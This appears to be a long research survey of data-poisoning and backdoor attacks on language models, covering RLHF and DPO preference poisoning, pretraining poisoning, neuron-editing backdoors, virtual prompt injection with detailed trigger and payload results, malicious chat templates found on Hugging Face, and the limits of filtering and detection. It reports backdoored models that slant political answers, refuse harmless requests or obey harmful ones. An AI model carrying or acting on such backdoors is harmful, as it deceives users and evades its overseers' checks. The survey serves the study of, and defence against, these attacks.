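Rando and Tramèr imagine an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to them, and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The annotator wants anyone to be able to add that word to any request and get an answer that the assistant would otherwise refuse to give. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering part of a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train assistants to be harmless. They used it to train LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

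Corrupting the reward model was easy. Its task was to pick which of two responses people would find less harmful, and an unpoisoned reward model was right 73% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) cut accuracy on prompts with the secret word to 42.5%, which is below 50% and so means that the reward model now tended to favour the more harmful response. The results for the smaller model show that the finished assistant was much harder to corrupt.

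| Poisoned share of comparisons | Reward model's accuracy, no trigger | Reward model's accuracy, trigger present | Backdoor in the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No |
| 3% | 74% | 38% | No |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Yes, and stronger |

At 4%, the reward model was already almost as corrupted as it would get, but the assistant still behaved well. So most of the difficulty must lie in the step from the reward model to the assistant.

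An attacker who poisons instruction data writes the response, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce it. A dishonest annotator's false comparisons affect the assistant only through the reward model, which scores responses that the assistant itself generates during reinforcement learning. The backdoor takes hold only if the assistant generates harmful responses to prompts containing the secret word, and those responses score well, often enough to change its behavior. If it refuses every time, there are no harmful responses for the reward model to score highly.

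Another possible reason, according to Rando and Tramèr, is that honest annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate many labels that look like mistakes and may tolerate malicious ones in the same way.

Poisoning 3% of the comparisons was enough when the poisoned prompts all concerned murder, but the secret word then had little effect on other harmful topics. The universal backdoor needed 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons in this dataset, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical for a real attacker.

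Their set-up favored the attacker in some ways. They assumed that nobody checks the labels, that one person both writes the prompt and compares the responses, and that the developer reuses the same prompts for reinforcement learning. Having a second person compare the responses would halve the attacker's influence. Searching the data for harmful content would not help, since harmlessness data is supposed to contain harmful requests and responses.

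Rando and Tramèr also concluded that RLHF made their backdoor generalize. When they trained models on the same poisoned data by imitation alone, the secret word did not work on unfamiliar requests, but after RLHF it did. RLHF may have been responsible with their data, but Souly and colleagues later used ordinary fine-tuning to plant a phrase that switches off refusals, so reinforcement learning can't be essential.

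### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference comparisons, without a reward model. This might remove the obstacle that Rando and Tramèr encountered. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO.

Other results are much less favourable to the attacker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons, twenty times as many, and reached attack success rates of only 30% with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. Yet both models had learned the preferences in the poisoned data. The Qwen model assigned a higher probability to the poisoned response than to its alternative for 1.3% of prompts before training and 99.6% afterwards.

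*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* suggests that the apparent contradiction may come from DPO's relative objective, and this explanation fits the results. DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another, so the first can become the more likely of the two while remaining far less likely than many other responses. In an invented example, a poisoned response starts with a probability of one in a million and its alternative with one in a thousand. If training lowers the alternative to one in ten million, the poisoned response becomes more likely than the alternative, but the model will still almost never produce it.

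An attacker may not need a job as an annotator if the developer trains on feedback from ordinary users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested this by planting false knowledge through users' ratings of responses. With DPO and 10% of the comparisons poisoned, the planted answer appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended responses. The effect is small for so much poisoned data, but even that rate of false claims could do damage.

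The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable because the payloads differ too much. But the studies mostly support the point in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) that preferences affect the trained model less directly than numerical rewards do, which makes their effect harder for an attacker to predict.

### Pretraining text

Anyone can publish poisoned text on the public web, where developers collect enormous amounts of training data. The attacker doesn't have to be hired, submit a dataset or break into anything, but has almost no control after publishing the text. The developer may never collect the page, or may filter it out, and will certainly train the model further before releasing it.

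Further training may not remove a backdoor planted in pretraining. 凤凰网 reported in November 2026 on a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, in which one such backdoor survived clean instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers controlled the whole pretraining process, however, so the study doesn't measure how likely an outsider's text is to get through a real developer's collection and filtering.

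### Finished weights

Someone who controls the weights has none of these uncertainties, because they can test the backdoor before anyone else receives the model. The simplest route is to download an open model, train it further on poisoned examples and publish the result. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a security researcher who poisoned an open model in about an hour for less than $100.

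A backdoor can be added without training, by directly editing a few of a model's neurons, the small units that make up the network. *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study published by Zeng, Severi and colleagues in November 2026, describes a method called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten neurons. In one model with 8 billion parameters, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons made the model write a planted command in at least 98.8% of the tests that contained the trigger and in none of the tests without it.

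Zeng and colleagues call two larger models "equally vulnerable", which slightly overstates their results. According to their summary, the attack on one of these models, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded 51% of the time in one version and 84% in another. Even the lower rate would be serious in a program that runs commands all day. The edited Qwen model also performed much like the original on tests of mathematics and of work at a computer terminal, so an ordinary evaluation would have given little reason to suspect a backdoor.

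The study also tested a detector, built by an AI agent, that examines a model's weights without the original model for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the untouched ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) therefore presents the threat as detectable.

That seems fair for this kind of tampering. But Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas their edits change a few weights by a lot. A detector that looks for a few strange neurons might therefore miss a backdoor planted with poisoned training data.

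An employee who can write to a company's model files before release could alter a model just as outsiders do before uploading one, and inspecting the training data would not reveal the change. The attack may not require much expertise. Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found it without human guidance in February 2026.

### The supply chain of a coding agent

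A single product can be exposed to several of these routes at once. *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how attackers can hijack coding agents by poisoning the datasets or checkpoints used after pretraining. Either route can let the attacker run programs on the victim's computer (remote code execution).

A company that wants its own coding agent might download an open model, most likely as a copy that someone else has compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Zeng and colleagues note that the checkpoint people run is often such a copy, or a version that a stranger has fine-tuned or merged with another model. The company might then train the model further on a public dataset and connect it to the company's source code. The model's developer, the person who compressed it and everyone who contributed to the dataset could each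 have planted a backdoor. Even if the company read every line of the dataset, it could still inherit a backdoor from the checkpoint.

Choosing the dataset that produces the best scores does little to keep out poisoned data. In the preference experiments from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, training on the poisoned data still improved the models' results on the benchmark, so a developer who judged the data by that benchmark would have had a reason to keep it.

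What the payload can do depends largely on the agent's permissions. A planted command can be very short, because it only has to fetch a longer program from the attacker's server. That program can then do whatever the agent could, such as read passwords or change source code. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend checking where the agent's model came from, keeping credentials and production systems out of the agent's reach, and logging the commands it runs. Restricting permissions limits the damage whichever route the attacker took, even if nobody has found the backdoor.

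### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, mostly on their own copies of models, though accounts of the subject don't always make this clear. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, says that hidden conditional behaviour in a model "has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model that spread false information and looked just like the genuine one on a public hub. The model really was uploaded, but as a demonstration, as the post says in its next sentence. It showed that a hub would host such a model, but not that a criminal had tried to upload one.

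Criminals use model hubs. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest such hub, in November 2026. Two separate actors had uploaded malicious models to five of them, and these five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims in the title is an upper limit because it is based on downloads, and one person can download a model several times.

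Some of these models come very close to a backdoor. Each file included a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. In one actor's models, if the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a hidden instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other actor's files contained a Windows trojan, and their templates added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan if the user ran it.

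The first of these is closer to an automated prompt injection than to a backdoor by the definition used here, because the condition was in the template and the weights were unchanged. Anyone who opened the template could read the planted instruction, and replacing the template would remove it. To the user, though, it looks exactly like a backdoor, with a trigger, a payload and normal behaviour the rest of the time.

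According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. Disabling a repository doesn't remove copies that people already have, and one of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another model distributor, where it had 173 downloads.

A second case from the same week had even less to do with weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes research by the security company JFrog on an AI agent that was publishing fake models. One model, presented as a version of Llama, had a password-stealing program in its files. The agent tested the program on its own machine and so published its own keys. JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

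Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an attacker trained or edited a backdoor into a language model's weights and used it against real users. The behavior CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 is perhaps the closest candidate, but CrowdStrike doubts that anyone intended it.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. Attackers may not have bothered with weights, since a malicious template or script is easier to write and works immediately. But people have also looked much harder for malicious files than for malicious weights. Düzgün's scan searched for suspicious templates and hidden programs, so it would have missed a backdoor in a model's weights. Searching weights on the same scale is not yet practical. A detector with the Lazarus study's false positive rate would flag about 317,000 of 3.27 million models that had no backdoor, and a person would then have to rule out a backdoor in each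 one.

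## What is virtual prompt injection, and how well did it work?

In virtual prompt injection, the attacker chooses a trigger scenario and a virtual prompt, an unseen instruction that the model follows in that scenario. Yan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. In their example, the scenario is "discussing Joe Biden" and the virtual prompt is "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When a user types "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan.", the backdoored model answers as if the user had also typed the virtual prompt. It answers questions about other subjects normally.

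Formally, let $x$ be the user's request, $p$ the virtual prompt and $\mathcal{X}_t$ the set of requests that fit the trigger scenario. The symbol $\oplus$ means joining two texts together. The backdoored model $M$ should behave as follows:

$$
M(x) =
\begin{cases}
\text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t,\\
\text{response to } x & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Nobody could list every request about Joe Biden, so a description defines the set, and the model has to learn its boundaries from examples. A question about the 2020 election, for example, might or might not count.

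Most backdoors need something extra in the input, but in virtual prompt injection the trigger is what the user is asking about, so Yan and colleagues classify the attack, strictly speaking, as targeted poisoning. This distinction doesn't make the user any safer, but it does mean that a defender can't remove the trigger without changing the request.

The formula doesn't specify which model's response to $x \oplus p$ the model should give. It could be the response the same model would have given before anyone tampered with it, or that of a more capable model. The experimental results were much closer to the second.

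### How training conveys the hidden instruction

The attacker in this study can add a few examples to a model's instruction data but cannot control the training process or the model afterwards. The developer and users are honest.

Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary request about the topic with a response that follows both the request and the virtual prompt, but the attacker leaves the virtual prompt out of the example. The responses differ in content but share a slant, so the model can fit them all by learning to apply that slant whenever the topic comes up. It then also applies the slant to requests about the topic that were not in the training data.

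A developer who searched the data for suspicious instructions would find none, because the examples contain neither the virtual prompt nor a description of the scenario. A person reading an example would see a normal question and a rather critical answer.

### What happened to Alpaca

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. They replaced 520 of its 52,000 training examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones. The slanted responses came from text-davinci-003, which had also written Alpaca's original training responses. The virtual prompt, milder than the one in the Biden example, was an instruction to express subtly more negative sentiment towards the topic where appropriate.

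They then gave the model the same requests about Biden, OpenAI and abortion that they had given ordinary Alpaca. ChatGPT scored each response from −5 to +5 for sentiment towards the topic, and scores below zero counted as negative. To check for side effects, they also gave the model 218 general requests, and GPT-4 rated the responses' quality from 1 to 10.

They compared the backdoored model with several others, including ordinary Alpaca with the same prompt openly added to each request and Alpaca trained on data poisoned by AutoPoison, a method described in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The table gives the share of negative responses.

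| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Alpaca, with the prompt given openly | 11% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca, poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
| Alpaca, with virtual prompt injection | 44.5% | 72% | 32% |
| text-davinci-003, with the prompt given openly | 44% | 76.5% | 34% |

The general requests showed no sign of the attack. The backdoored models scored between 5.0 and 5.2 for quality, and ordinary Alpaca scored 5.1.

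Yan and colleagues also tested adding the same requests to the training data with ordinary responses. The share of negative responses was then 0.5% for Biden, 4% for OpenAI and 8.5% for abortion. The slant in the training responses must therefore have caused the change, rather than extra training on these topics.

The backdoors also had little effect beyond their target topics. Yan and colleagues tested each model on nine related subjects. The model with the Biden backdoor was negative about Kamala Harris in 1.5% of responses, up from 0%, and about Donald Trump in 36%, up from 35.5%. A company comparing how each model treated Biden and Trump would have found the poisoned model more even-handed than the original. The largest side effect was on DeepMind, where the OpenAI backdoor raised the share of negative responses from 6.2% to 11.5%.

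The attack also worked for positive slants, though the increase was limited for Biden and OpenAI because ordinary Alpaca was already positive about them in 82% or slightly more of its responses. The attack raised these shares to 93% and 97%, respectively. For abortion, it raised the positive share from 35.5% to 73%.

### Why the backdoor outdid an open request

When the researchers explicitly asked ordinary Alpaca for a negative slant on Biden, 11% of its responses had one. The backdoored model produced a negative slant in 44.5% of responses with no such instruction in the prompt. It seems strange that the hidden instruction worked about four times as well as the visible one.

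The last row of the table explains most of this. Alpaca is not very good at following instructions, so a subtle request about tone often has little effect on it. The teacher is much better, and the poisoned examples contain its responses to the prompt. The backdoored model learned to imitate those responses, so it didn't have to interpret the prompt. On all three topics, its share of negative responses came within five percentage points of the teacher's.

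The low rate of negative responses on abortion is little evidence that Alpaca resisted the slant. The teacher itself gave negative responses on abortion only 34% of the time when openly told to. The poisoned data presumably contained about the same share of negative responses, and the backdoored model reproduced nearly all of that negativity. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to slant because the pretraining data contained so much discussion of it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject with fewer established associations. But the positive slant on abortion produced a larger shift than the other two positive slants, which fits poorly with the idea that opinions on the subject are hard to move.

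The pretraining explanation may still be partly right. Shu and colleagues tried to make models mention various names, and the effect was largest for a fictional brand that the models had probably never encountered in pretraining.

AutoPoison is the attack most similar to virtual prompt injection. It also pairs ordinary requests with responses written under a hidden instruction, but it is meant to change the model's behaviour everywhere, so it has no trigger scenario and the requests can be about anything. Shu and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training data and found little loss of fluency. In one experiment the model worked the name "McDonald's" into its answers, and in another it refused harmless requests and gave plausible reasons.

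That approach suits an advertiser better than an attacker targeting one politician. Only seven of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions mention Joe Biden, so a random sample of 520 would probably include none of them. Surprisingly, AutoPoison still had some effect on responses about Biden, perhaps because the teacher model sometimes mentioned him unprompted. The comparison is slightly unfair to AutoPoison, since Shu and colleagues didn't design it to target a single topic.

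### A marker in Python code

Sentiment is a matter of degree, so Yan and colleagues also tested a payload that is either present or absent. The trigger scenario was writing Python code, and the virtual prompt was an instruction to include a line that prints a harmless message. A real attacker would presumably want to insert something harmful, but this line is easy to count.

With 520 poisoned examples in its training data, the model included the line in 39.6% of its answers to 164 Python problems. Ordinary Alpaca never included it unprompted, and did so in only 6.1% of answers when openly told to. The backdoored model also included the line in 3% of its Java answers, so the backdoor had a small effect outside Python. It didn't make the model worse at programming. The backdoored model solved 21 of the 164 problems and ordinary Alpaca solved 16, a difference small enough to be luck.

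The attack fell much further short of the teacher on code than on sentiment, since text-davinci-003 included the line 95.7% of the time when told to. Yan and colleagues suggest several reasons. In the poisoned examples, the model had to write programs from a description, but in the test problems it had to complete partly written ones. The line also had nothing to do with the request, and it could go anywhere in the code, so there was no fixed pattern to learn.

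With AutoPoison, the line appeared in 0% of answers on this task. Alpaca's training data includes 131 instructions about Python, so a random sample of 520 would contain only one or two of them.

The technique also worked for a harmless purpose, making a model reason step by step, and raised Alpaca's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 5.5% to 15.5%, compared with 8.6% when the researchers put the instruction in the prompt. The "poisoned" examples contained worked solutions, so this is close to ordinary training on good examples. The model learns the same way in both cases, which is partly why the malicious version is hard to rule out by looking at the method.

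### How few examples, and how large a model?

Most of the effect on Biden came from the first few dozen examples. With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, 26% of responses about him were negative. With 52 examples the share was 40%, and with 520, or 1% of the data, it was 44.5%. Poisoning more than 1% made no further difference.

Yan and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the test questions. One question asks which president Biden served under as vice president, and another asks for his key achievements. A model can't easily answer either negatively without ignoring the question. If this explanation is right, 44.5% understates how thoroughly the model had learned the slant, because a large share of the 200 requests couldn't be answered negatively.

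The Python marker needed more examples. It began to appear when 0.5% of the data, or 260 examples, was poisoned, and its frequency levelled off at 2%. These thresholds are specific to Alpaca's dataset, and whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more is a separate question.

The effect of model size is less clear. When Yan and colleagues went from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 13 billion, the negative slant hardly changed and the Python marker became less common. They suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring noise in the training data, such as an irrelevant line of code.

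To test still larger models, the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The table shows the share of the backdoored models' responses that were negative.

| Parameters | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33% | 61% | 16% |
| 13 billion | 35.5% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
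| 30 billion | 39% | 65.5% | 21% |
| 65 billion | 40.5% | 72.5% | 28% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable unless the attack is already as effective as it can be. The trend is plausible, but each figure comes from 200 responses, so a gap of a few points between neighbouring rows means little. The abortion backdoor barely worked in the smaller models, since unpoisoned models trained in the same way already gave negative responses 12.5% and 14% of the time.

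Later evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on data that included slanted answers about Biden. Larger models generally learned more of the slant, but the trend was statistically significant only after five passes through the data, not after one or two. In the Gemma-2 family, larger models learned less.

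Shu and colleagues had found similarly mixed results in three older models. The largest was the easiest to train to mention McDonald's, but the mid-sized one learned to refuse requests the fastest. The results seem to depend heavily on the payload and the model family, so finding out how a particular model would respond will probably require testing it.

### Why quality filtering worked, and where it didn't

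The slant lowered the quality of the answers. The average rating given by GPT-4 fell from 7.3 for ordinary Alpaca to 5.3 for the backdoored model on questions about Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 on OpenAI, and from 7.4 to 6.4 on abortion. GPT-4 rated each answer against the user's actual request, without seeing the virtual prompt, so answers that followed the hidden instruction scored lower.

The teacher's ratings fell by a similar amount, from 7.8 to 5.7 on Biden, when it followed the prompt openly. Yan and colleagues conclude that the slant itself causes the drop, rather than clumsy training. They had found the bias hard to spot by reading individual responses, but it was obvious in GPT-4's ratings averaged over 200 responses.

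If poisoned responses are lower in quality than clean ones, a developer can look for them before training. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT score every training example for accuracy, discarded those below a threshold, and trained new models on the rest. Other researchers had devised this filtering method to train a better Alpaca on less data. Filtering reduced the attack's effect to roughly the level of a clean model for the Python marker, both slants on OpenAI and the negative slant on Biden. The effect weakened but persisted for the positive slant on Biden and both slants on abortion.

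The table shows the results alongside how much the teacher's quality rating fell when it followed each prompt. The counts of remaining examples are approximate because they come from multiplying each filtered dataset's published size by its poisoning rate.

| Payload | Fall in the teacher's quality rating | Poisoned examples left, out of 520 | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 0.03% |
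| Negative about Biden | 2.1 | 14 | 0.15% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Biden | 0.6 | 106 | 1.14% |
| Python marker | – | 6 | 0.07% |

The filter was better at catching poisoned examples when the slant had lowered their quality more. An answer that is slightly too favorable to Biden can still be accurate and complete, so ChatGPT had no strong reason to give it a lower rating.

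These figures also make the defence look weaker than it does in the paper's summary. Yan and colleagues say that filtering greatly reduces the poisoning rate, but for the positive slant on Biden the rate rose from 1% to 1.14%. The filter discarded about 82% of the dataset. Discarding the same amount at random would have left about 92 of the 520 poisoned examples, fewer than the 106 that survived. For the positive slant on abortion, the filter did only slightly better than chance. Any protection it gave in these two cases came mainly from training on much less data, including fewer poisoned examples.

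Discarding four-fifths of a dataset may be acceptable for Alpaca, whose data contained many poor examples, but a developer who has paid professionals for every answer would be less willing to do it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filtering more strictly. It mixed 100 poisoned examples, also built around a topic, with 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics, and allowed each filter to flag only 2% of the data, about the true share of poison. The filters included three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that rated quality. Most configurations caught no poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

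That attack was designed to extract private data, so its examples didn't necessarily have the flaws that a political slant introduces. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) is closer in subject. It planted several kinds of bias, including targeted advertisements and slanted narratives, and found shortcomings in filters based on how predictable the text is, bias detectors, and language models used as raters. Quality filtering is probably still worth doing, since it removes bad examples whether or not anyone planted them, but passing the filter is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

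### Asking for an unbiased answer

Yan and colleagues also tried a defence for someone who already has a poisoned model. They added a sentence to every request asking the model to respond accurately and avoid any potential bias. This had almost no effect on the slanted answers and reduced the Python marker somewhat, though much less than filtering did.

They conclude that a defense applied when the model is in use may not be enough to undo what it learned in training. The earlier comparison suggests a more specific reason. Explicitly asking Alpaca to be negative had only a modest effect, so there was little reason to expect that explicitly asking it to be neutral would have a large one. The model also has no separate hidden instruction that a second instruction could cancel, because it has learned to answer questions about Biden negatively.

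The defence worked better on a more capable model, as would be expected if weak instruction-following is part of the problem. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the Biden backdoor in GPT-3.5, which then gave negative responses 29% of the time. With the added sentence, the rate fell to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%. A user would also need some reason to add the sentence.

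### How far to trust the measurements

In these experiments, ChatGPT wrote the test requests, scored the sentiment and filtered the data; text-davinci-003 wrote the slanted responses; and GPT-4 rated the quality. All three are OpenAI models, so they may share blind spots.

In one published example of a "negative" response, the models were asked about Biden's position on gun violence. Ordinary Alpaca described his proposals and called him a strong supporter of prevention. The backdoored model listed similar proposals but added that many critics think he has not done enough. ChatGPT scored the backdoored model's answer −2. Most people would probably agree that this answer is less favourable, though many newspaper articles make the same criticism.

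Other scores are harder to defend. When asked about possible long-term effects of abortion, ordinary Alpaca listed medical and psychological harms and received −3. The question largely invited that answer, so the score partly reflects the question. This problem affects the clean and backdoored models alike, and it can't explain a jump from 0% to 44.5% on the same 200 requests. But it makes the absolute percentages less reliable than the differences between models.

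A more serious limitation is that ChatGPT produced the test requests by the same procedure as the requests in the poisoned examples. The researchers excluded close matches in wording, but the two sets must still resemble each other in style. Real users ask vaguer questions, make spelling mistakes and mention Biden in the middle of a conversation about something else, and the study doesn't show how the slant would carry over to such messages.

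The Python marker test doesn't need the sentiment judge, because a simple text search can find the line. It also avoids part of this problem, because the test problems came from an existing benchmark. Its success rate of 39.6% is lower than 72%, but it is perhaps the most reliable number in the paper.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few combinations of scenario and prompt, and that more complicated ones might be harder to plant. The main model they attacked, Alpaca, is also very old by the field's standards. The ordinary version solved fewer than one in ten of the Python problems, and a developer today would start from a far more capable model that had already gone through several rounds of training.

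### Tests on newer models

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, including one named virtual prompt injection, so it might show whether the attack works elsewhere. The table gives that attack's success rates, with the rates for the same models without the trigger in brackets.

| Model | Slanted sentiment | Refusal of harmless requests | Compliance with harmful requests |
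|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14% (2%) | 99% (under 1%) | 82% (38%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 82% (3%) | 91% (under 1%) | 96% (12%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 39% (6%) | 93% (under 1%) | 82% (38%) |
| Mistral-7B | 73% (under 1%) | 92% (under 1%) | 88% (62%) |

In this test, however, Li and colleagues used a fixed phrase as the trigger rather than a topic. They put the words "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each instruction, whatever it was about, so a model can detect the trigger without understanding the subject. Their summary of attacks lists the trigger as a topic, so a reader who skipped the appendix could easily mistake these results for a replication of Yan and colleagues' work. The results show that a fixed phrase can set off several payloads, with very uneven success for sentiment.

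In the last column, the backdoor's 88% is hardly an increase, because the unmodified Mistral-7B already complied with about 84% of the harmful requests. The more noticeable change is that the backdoored model complied less often without the phrase, presumably because its new training data included refusals.

Li and colleagues tried several defences on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. With the refusal payload, brief further training on 100 clean examples cut this attack's success rate from 99% to 11%, and CleanGen, a method that replaces suspicious words as the model writes, cut it to almost zero. With harmful requests, the same defences left the rate at 77% and 35%. It is unclear how large those last reductions were, because the paper gives two starting rates for harmful requests, 95% in the defence results and 82% in the main results. The 95% looks like a copying error, because it matches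 the attack's main result on a different task, classifying sentiment, and the starting rates for the other four attacks match their sentiment results too. If it is an error, further training on clean examples lowered the rate only from 82% to 77%.

Bowen and colleagues came closer to the original experiment, but they imagined an accident in which a company trains a model on news articles without noticing that the articles lean one way. They had Claude 3, an Anthropic model, write questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. Then they mixed up to 100 of these examples into a set of 5,000 and fine-tuned several OpenAI models on it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible bias scores on new questions about Biden. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the smaller GPT-4o mini after training, but not the other biased models.

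So the slant is not limited to Alpaca, and far more capable models can learn it from a similarly small number of examples. But Bowen and colleagues scored the models only on questions about Biden, so their results don't show whether the models stayed fair to everyone else, as backdoored models would, or became negative in general.

The most direct recent test is by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. In one group, the models turn negative whenever the conversation concerns Elon Musk, with no special word or phrase to set them off. The strongest backdoor in each model produced these shares of negative responses:

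| Model | Prompts about Musk | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 92% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% |

Most of these rates are well above those Yan and colleagues achieved, but Hughes and colleagues usually poisoned 10% of the data, ten times the share in the main Alpaca experiments, and nothing suggests that they asked for subtlety. The last column is limited evidence of precision because the judge counted only negativity towards Musk in responses that discussed him. A model that had become negative about everyone could still score 0% on prompts about other things. Yan and colleagues' tests on related topics are better evidence.

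In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues also trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to drop its refusals when a prompt contained one of several phrases for Joe Biden. Phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the poisoned data, then worked up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned "prominent American politician" as the trigger. In Alpaca, by contrast, a backdoor for Biden had hardly affected responses about Trump. The payloads and training data differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this discrepancy, but an attacker who describes a trigger scenario in words evidently can't be sure that the model will learn that same scenario.

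A trigger scenario can also be a type of task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention a particular year, animal, place or name whenever they wrote a certain kind of text, such as a poem from a given title. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and tested 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. In 11 of them, the best of 16 versions of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The average over all versions and models was 38.8%, close to the figure for the Python marker in Alpaca. Here too, a text search scored the outputs, rather than a judge.

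The planted words appeared in an average of 0.47% of responses to other tasks, and in at most 6.6% for any single version. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its vulnerability. The attack's average success rate fell as the requested text got longer, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000.

One attempt to repeat the Biden experiment failed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that reran a number of published attacks, reported a 0% rate of negative responses about Biden in every model it tested. This suggests that the attack doesn't work automatically, but a rate of exactly zero in every model could as easily come from a fault in the data or the scoring as from resistance in the models, especially since Hughes and colleagues reached 95% with a model of only 1 billion parameters.

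## How much poisoned data does it take, and does clean data dilute it?

Most early studies reported the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% of Alpaca's examples, for instance, and Rando and Tramèr needed to poison 5% of their preference comparisons. If an attacker has to control a fixed share, large models should be hard to poison, because they train on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An earlier study of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. That would be roughly 155,000 documents of average length for the 13-billion-parameter model, but only about 7,000 for a model with 600 million parameters.

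The percentages partly reflected how researchers designed their experiments. If every run uses a dataset of the same size, the number of poisoned examples and their share rise together, so researchers can't tell which one matters. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately.

### 250 documents

Researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This behavior is easy to measure during pretraining, though few attackers would want it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50.

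The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. It worked on the largest model even though those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, less than a twentieth of their 0.0035% share for the smallest model.

The term "near-constant" in the paper's title is fair, though the models differed a little. In the charts in Anthropic's own account of the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, all four models finished with similar increases.

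These results could still come from two effects that happen to cancel out. Larger models might learn more from each poisoned example, as Bowen and colleagues found for most of the models they tested, while larger datasets dilute the poison. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. This made little difference, but the test covers only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

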